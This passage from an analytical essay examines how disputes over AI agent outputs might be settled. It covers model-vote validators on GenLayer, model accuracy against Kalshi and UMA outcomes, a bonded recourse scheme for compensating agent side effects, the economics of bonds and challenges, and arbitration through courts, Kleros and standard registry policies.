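GenLayer is a blockchain whose validators each run a language model, so its contracts can include instructions in ordinary language and use material from the web. One validator in a small random group proposes a result. The others judge whether it is equivalent under a rule that the contract's developer wrote, so they don't have to reproduce it word for word. The majority decides, and a party that disagrees can appeal to a larger group.

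This gets around the requirement for identical outputs, but the validators may still share blind spots, as in any vote among models.

Kota tested a similar idea on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market whose own staff decide the outcomes. Three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) received the same search results and judged whether each event had happened. The best single model agreed with Kalshi on 82.4% of the questions. A vote weighted by confidence raised that to 83.4%. When the models received each other's reasoning and could revise their answers, the figure fell to about 76%, because models that were confidently wrong led others to abandon correct answers.

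Agreement between the models helped separate reliable answers from doubtful ones. When all three gave the same answer with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. On the remaining questions, the weighted vote was right only about 70% of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 59% overall. Accuracy also varied by subject, from above 92% in sports and finance to below 67% for cryptocurrencies and companies. Stronger models may do better, since these were small or older ones. Kota also cites a Chainlink Labs test in which a single-model judge scored 99.7% on sports but 84 to 85% on politics and cryptocurrencies.

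Most of these questions were never disputed. Wen and colleagues took 259 that were and asked five models with web access to predict UMA's final decision from information available before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's decision in 89.6% of cases, and the weakest model did so in 71.4%.

Those figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model that made UMA's mistakes would get a higher score. A model that answered that Ukraine had signed no mineral deal would have lost a point. The models may also have found other people's arguments about the dispute online. The results suggest that a model could often replace the voters at much lower cost, but they don't show that it would correct the voters' mistakes.

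### Agreeing on the compensation in advance

Much of the difficulty disappears if the parties decide before the call what evidence will count and how much a given error is worth. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, build a system on this principle for AI agents that change other companies' data. Their main example is an agent that deletes too many rows from a database:

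1. Before the agent acts, its operator registers a contract. This names the part of the database concerned, the method of repair, the acceptable evidence, a formula for the payout and its upper limit. The operator also locks up a bond that covers the limit.
2. The agent deletes the rows, and the connecting software signs a record of what it did.
3. A repair program restores a backup and signs a record of what it could not recover.
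4. The formula turns the two records into a payout. Anyone can object during a waiting period, as with UMA.

A claim with weak or missing evidence goes to arbitration, for which the prototype uses Kleros's interface. Evidence counts as strong if anyone can reproduce it or if the company that runs the database has signed it. A record that only the agent's operator has signed goes to arbitration. The system doesn't cover harms such as leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to a reputation, because nobody can limit or measure them beforehand.

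In simulated database accidents, the system cut uncompensated harm by about half, compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow account run by one company did equally well, but with the blockchain no single company can refuse to pay, block a complaint or delete the history. Bindschaedler and colleagues have put the contracts on a public test network.

For the invoice, such a contract could define the loss as the amount overpaid minus whatever the supplier refunds, and accept the supplier's signed statement as evidence. The company would first ask the supplier for the 360 euros, and the service would owe only the rest. This works because there is an obvious way to check an invoice total later and to measure the harm from an error, but no obvious way to do either for a misleading summary.

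### When is a dispute worth the trouble?

Suppose a challenger wins with probability *w*, receives a reward *R* for winning, loses a bond *B* otherwise, and spends *c* on checking and arguing either way. A dispute pays only if

wR − (1 − w)B > c

Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the equivalent condition for their system, where the reward is the other side's bond. It rearranges to

w > (B + c) / (R + B)

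On UMA, if each side posts a $750 bond and checking costs $4, the challenger needs a 50.3% chance of winning, *w*, to break even. If the challenger received only half of the loser's bond, the required chance would rise to 67%. *w* depends on the judges as well as on the facts.

Calls on AGNT2 cost 0.001 to 0.01 token. At the lower price, and if a token is worth a dollar, a challenger whose only reward is a refund of the fee can gain at most a tenth of a cent. Liu and colleagues assume that an AI check with a web search costs 20 cents, about five minutes of a person's time costs 1 dollar, and twenty minutes costs 4 dollars. Kota reports that a bot built for UMA resolves questions for about half a cent each, which is still five times the fee. At that fee, a refund alone would not cover the cost of a dispute, even if the challenger were certain to win and posted no bond.

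The table shows how large the reward has to be if the challenger has a 90% chance of winning and posts a bond of one dollar:

| Method of checking | Cost | Reward needed | As a multiple of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA's bot | $0.005 | $0.12 | 117 |
| AI with web search | $0.20 | $0.33 | 333 |
| A person, 5 minutes | $1 | $1.22 | 1,222 |
| A person, 20 minutes | $4 | $4.56 | 4,556 |

These figures cover only the challenger's own costs. If the loser also has to pay three jurors for twenty minutes each, another 12 dollars is at stake. Under Kleros's rules, as Bindschaedler and colleagues describe them, the winner gets its arbitration fee back from the loser's deposit. That discourages frivolous claims, but a caller with a good case still has to put up the money first.

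**Larger penalties** make it worthwhile to complain, but also to gamble on a dispute. With a reward of 100 dollars, a bond of 1 dollar and a 20-cent check, a dispute is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above 1.2%. If the judges sometimes make mistakes, people could profit by challenging correct answers at random. Raising the bond to 100 dollars lifts the threshold to 50.1%, but many callers with good cases couldn't afford to risk that much.

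A penalty equal to the actual harm would be fairer, but the service couldn't pay it out of its fees. If it gets 1% of totals wrong and each error costs 360 euros, the expected compensation is 3.60 euros per call, or 3,600 times a fee of 0.001 euros. Under the rule that a bond must cover all open claims, a service with 1,000 unsettled calls and a limit of 500 euros per call would also have to lock up half a million euros.

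**Bundled claims** spread the cost of one ruling over many calls. The last column of the table also gives the number of refunds a caller would have to combine. Bundling helps if one cause explains all the errors, such as a software update that made the service drop the decimal point on every invoice from one supplier. If the errors are unrelated, someone has to check each invoice, and the cost grows as fast as the refunds.

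A random sample avoids this. Suppose an AI judge checks 300 answers at 20 cents each, finds that 5% are wrong, and orders a refund of 5% of all fees. The checks cost 60 dollars in total, and the refund reaches that amount only after 1.2 million calls.

A service could also post one 750-dollar bond each day on a claim such as "at least 97% of today's totals match their invoices". A challenger who spends 60 dollars on a sample and has a 90% chance of winning would expect to make 540 dollars. But the invoices are private, so only the service's customers could check a sample, and each would see only its own invoices.

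### Courts, arbitrators and strangers

Companies have long handled such problems with ordinary contracts. The company and the extraction service could agree that the printed amount due is the correct answer, that the company has 60 days to complain, and that the service pays for overpayments up to a limit. They could also name an arbitrator. Without such terms, the company may have little to claim, because AI providers commonly disclaim accuracy and cap their liability.

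A court can settle questions that a smart contract cannot, such as what "total" meant in context. It can also hear witnesses, order a party to produce records and take money from someone who refuses to pay. The European Small Claims Procedure covers cross-border claims of up to 5,000 euros, so the company could use it to claim 360 euros. It would first have to identify the service's operator, and on AGNT2 it may know only the operator's key.

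Arbitration is private and often faster than going to court, and more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts enforce foreign awards. The parties normally have to agree to arbitration. A blockchain jury can be part of the process. In a dispute over a lease in Mexico, the arbitrator referred the case to one such jury, Kleros, and incorporated its jurors' decision into the award, which a Mexican court enforced in 2021.

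In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be argued on documents alone, if both sides agree to use it. The system summarizes the parties' claims, lets them check the summary, analyzes the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The invoice dispute would suit this format, since it involves a page, an answer and a statement. But the human arbitrator's time alone would cost far more than the fee for the original call.

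Ruan and Zhang argue that off-chain arbitration doesn't work for strangers. It requires shared terms, an arbitrator that both sides trust and a ruling that someone can enforce, and two programs that have just found each other in a registry have none of these. The number of agreements also grows quickly, since 1,000 companies form 499,500 possible pairs.

The argument is right about separate agreements for each pair, but a registry could require everyone who joins to accept the same terms, which takes only 1,000 agreements. Internet domain names have worked this way since 1999. Anyone who registers a .com name has to accept a standard dispute policy, so a trademark owner can bring a complaint against a stranger. A panel decides the case from the documents, and the company that manages the registration transfers the name if the complaint succeeds. Card networks also use common rules to handle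 disputed payments between strangers.

Ruan and Zhang would presumably object that whoever appoints the panel becomes a trusted intermediary, which AGNT2 is meant to avoid. But they offer no alternative yet for quality disputes, and UMA's voters, Kleros's jurors and GenLayer's models also have to be trusted. Cost is the bigger obstacle, since a domain-name complaint at the World Intellectual Property Organization starts at 1,500 dollars, the price of 1.5 million calls at a tenth of a cent each.
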